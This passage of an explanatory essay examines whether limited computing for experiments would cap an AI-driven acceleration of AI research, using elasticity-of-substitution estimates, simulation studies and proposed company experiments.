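Copying other companies' ideas doesn't remove the need for experiments. Even the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, which have relatively few chips, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*.

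A company could give its researchers the chips that now serve customers, but it could do this only once. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development and $2.7 billion on computing for users. Moving the $2.7 billion to research would have raised the computing budget for research by two-thirds and left the company with almost no revenue.

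Automated researchers also need chips to run on. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share must have started below 1%. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario of very fast AI progress, projects that the leading company will end up using 35% of its computing for experiments and only 5–10% for running its AI researchers.

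### How far labour can replace experiments

Economists have a standard formula for output that depends on two inputs. Here K is the computing available for experiments, L is research labour, and the two have equal weight:

**output = (½Kʳ + ½Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = (s − 1) ÷ s**

The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose K stays at 1 while automation raises L from 1 to 100. If s is 0.5, then r is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (½ + ½ ÷ 100), or 1.98. More labour shrinks the second term towards zero, but output can't exceed 2. If s is 2, then r is ½ and output is (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30.

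| Elasticity (s) | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,000 | None |

There is a ceiling whenever s is below 1, but it can be very high. The second row uses a value that Tom Davidson discusses in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). At that value, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold, which would still fit ten years of progress into four months.

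The ceiling also rises as companies add chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. If a company's computing power for experiments grew as fast, a ceiling of 2 would rise to 6.6 after a year. The objection is therefore strongest against an explosion within a few months, before much new hardware arrives.

People who expect an explosion have considered all of this. Forethought's simulations hold computing for experiments constant while research labour grows in step with software. The dispute is mostly about the value of s.

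### An estimate from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure s from the choices that OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, computing prices and training compute.

The method estimates s from how companies respond to prices. If labour becomes twice as expensive relative to computing, a company that can easily replace one with the other will buy much more computing per employee. The formula implies that the ratio of computing to labour rises by a factor of 2ˢ.

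They ran the calculation in two ways and got opposite answers.

| What counts as the second input | Estimated s | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Research computing | 2.58 | Labour can easily replace it |
| Experiments close to the size of a frontier model | −0.10 | Labour can't replace them |

The theory doesn't allow a negative s, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

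The answers differ because computing became cheaper while frontier models became much larger. If the price of computing halves and the largest training runs grow tenfold, a full-size experiment costs five times as much. Companies bought far more computing per employee as its price fell, which suggests that computing can replace labour. But the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages and companies kept paying it, which suggests that they couldn't do without such experiments.

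Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two results. They have better data for the first, but they point out that accounting for the size of frontier runs shouldn't have changed the estimate if the first result described research correctly.

The data are too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training. This assumption kept the number of frontier-sized experiments each company could run constant. They warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong.

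The one-third ratio comes from a press report on OpenAI's 2024 budget. Epoch AI notes that the report's categories are unclear, and its own estimate implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development as on final runs. A wrong ratio would affect the estimates of s only if the ratio changed from year to year.

The first estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. It falls to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate computing prices differently. The second figure is below the threshold of 1, although they describe the results as similar. With equal weights, it would imply a ceiling of about 325 times the original output, but that ceiling might not matter for years.

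A commenter on Davidson's post argued that the ratio of labour to computing has changed by several orders of magnitude over the history of AI research, so if the two were poor substitutes, one of them should already have become a hard bottleneck. Davidson found this persuasive and concluded that s is probably above 0.83 in the simple version of the formula. He thought the argument was weaker if the scarce input is experiments of nearly frontier size.

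### Why a strengthening loop could weaken again

Whitfill and Wu later worked with Cunningham and colleagues on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive. Its threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration, a 15% gain in research productivity for each point on Epoch AI's index, comes from two estimates:

- The efficiency of AI software and the effort that goes into improving it have both grown about threefold a year. On that record, 15% more research effort eventually buys about 15% more efficiency.
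- A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so a full point takes roughly 15%.

The actual gain has been only about 9% a point. It appears to be rising, but a shortage of experiments could push it down again. At s = 0.5, doubling research labour from its starting level raises output by 33%, while doubling it after it has grown tenfold adds less than 5%. A company's feedback loop could therefore strengthen for a while before a shortage of experiments limits it.

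Better AI can also bring in revenue that pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues included this slower loop in one version of their model but found too little evidence to estimate its strength.

### Spreading the same chips over more tasks

Even if experiments needed no computing power, the automated researchers themselves would. Tadepalli studies this problem in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He divides AI research into many tasks, all of which matter, and distinguishes two kinds of progress. AI becomes more capable when it can do tasks that only people could do before, and more efficient when it does more work with the same chips.

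Suppose a company has enough chips to run 1,000 AI researchers, and AI can do 20 of the 100 tasks that research requires. If the AI researchers are divided evenly, each of the 20 tasks gets 50 of them. When AI learns to do 80 tasks, each gets only 12 or 13. The company still benefits, because people can concentrate on the other 20 tasks, but its supply of AI labour hasn't grown. To put 50 AI researchers on every automated task without more chips, it needs software that is four times as efficient.

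Efficiency isn't enough by itself either, because people would still be slow at the tasks that AI can't do. Tadepalli therefore finds that an explosion requires both kinds of progress to outpace the growing difficulty of research, which means the return he calculates for each has to exceed 1.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
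| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

The efficiency figure means that each doubling of research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to keep up the pace. Tadepalli measures capability by the length of the tasks AI can complete, using METR's measurements. He estimates that each doubling of this length lets AI do about 60% of the research work that still required people.

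He warns against treating 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on the ranges he chose for uncertain inputs. The most important input is how fast efficiency improves. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of values for that input and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth.

The calculation also leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and including it could only make an explosion harder to sustain. But Tadepalli doesn't count it as a gain in capability when AI chooses research directions better than any person. If such judgement matters a lot, his figures may be too low.

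### When software gets ahead of the hardware

Automated researchers might also design a system that their company doesn't have enough chips to run. Burtsev's *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* explores this by comparing the computing power each level of ability requires with the computing power that exists. In his example, superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as AGI, the available computing power grows by about 28% a year, and getting from AGI to superintelligence through software alone would take 11.8 years.

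The outcome depends on how much computing is available when the software for AGI is ready. The delays below follow from his formulas.

| Computing available, compared with what AGI needs | Delay to AGI | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 8 times as much | None | None |
| Twice as much | None | About 4 years |
| Three-quarters as much | About 1 year | About 8 years |

Burtsev chose all these numbers as illustrations, and his growth rate is far below the recent rate of 3.3-fold a year. At the recent rate, computing power would grow 100-fold in just under four years, and hardware would stay ahead of software in most versions of this example.

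The faster software improves, the more likely hardware is to hold it back. In another of Burtsev's scenarios, software takes only 2.7 years to get from AGI to superintelligence. Computing power would grow about 25-fold in that time, so to avoid a delay, the company would need to start with at least four times as much as AGI requires.

### Ways to need less computing

Some of the replies to the objection have much better evidence than others.

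Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past. If efficiency triples in a year, a test that needed 3,000 chips needs only 1,000. This is a strong argument that automated researchers can do without more computing power, if they can keep running the same kind of test. But Whitfill and Wu explain that it doesn't help if tests have to be as large as the newest models, because better algorithms improve the test and the full run equally. A company with fixed hardware could still do only as many full-sized runs as before.

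Researchers test ideas on small models and extrapolate the results to larger ones. If a test that used a thousandth of the computing power of a full-sized run were always reliable, a company could run a thousand tests in place of one full-sized run. Because this is already normal practice, it would reduce the need for computing power further only if automated researchers learned to extrapolate from ever smaller tests.

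There is evidence that automated researchers would find it difficult to do without more computing power. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help large models most also take the most computing to find and check. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older kinds of model with and without individual innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of model size.

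Cunningham and colleagues suggest a less discouraging explanation. Companies were expanding their computing power throughout this period, so researchers had good reason to look for methods that suited larger models. With fixed hardware, they might look for different methods. Researchers can also test a method on small models of several sizes to see whether it helps more as size increases, though they can't be sure the trend will continue.

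**Better choice of experiments.** If only one experiment in ten teaches researchers anything useful, perfect judgement about which to run would give them ten times as many useful results from the same chips. Nobody knows the actual proportion. The evidence on AI's judgement is mixed, as were the results of Anthropic's test of what researchers should do next. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which experts rated AI's research ideas highly compared with people's, and another that found weaknesses in AI's judgement and execution.

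**Simulation.** Engineers already simulate computer networks and hardware failures instead of building whole clusters. Simulating how a new training method will perform is much harder, because researchers usually have to train a neural network to learn how it will behave. The argument that simulation could reduce the need for computing power is therefore still largely unproven.

Automated researchers work through inference, which means running a finished model. According to Tadepalli's main source on inference efficiency, the computing needed to reach a fixed score on a set of difficult science questions has fallen about 3.2-fold a year, apart from improvements in hardware. The 90% interval is 1.5 to 6.8, and the estimate is based on the prices of a small number of open models. A company can therefore expect to run more AI researchers on the same chips each year. The efficiency gain eases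 the shortage in Tadepalli's model, but it reduces the computing needed for experiments only when they consist of running models rather than training them.

### An experiment that could settle it

An AI company could test this most directly by giving equally skilled research teams different amounts of computing power and comparing their progress. With equal weights in the formula, a team whose computing power fell to a tenth would keep 43% of its output if s were 2, but only 18% if s were 0.5.

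The company would have to give teams very different amounts of computing. Doubling a team's computing would raise its output by 46% in the first case and 33% in the second, and research progress is so irregular that it would take many teams to tell these apart.

Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure s. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed a trial that varied labour and computing as something AI companies could do, and cited no results from one. They acknowledged that it would be expensive and suggested, as the cheapest substitute, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing or both. Managers may not know, since few have had their staff doubled while their computing stayed the same.

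Cunningham and colleagues also suggest using AI agents in place of human researchers. A company could give two groups of agents the same computing power for experiments but make one group 100 times larger, which would test the formula over the range that matters for an explosion. It would then have to check the best discoveries on a much larger model, since methods that work in small tests don't always work at larger scales. A poor result might reflect the weaknesses of current agents rather than a lack of computing power, so the company would need to repeat the test as its models improved.
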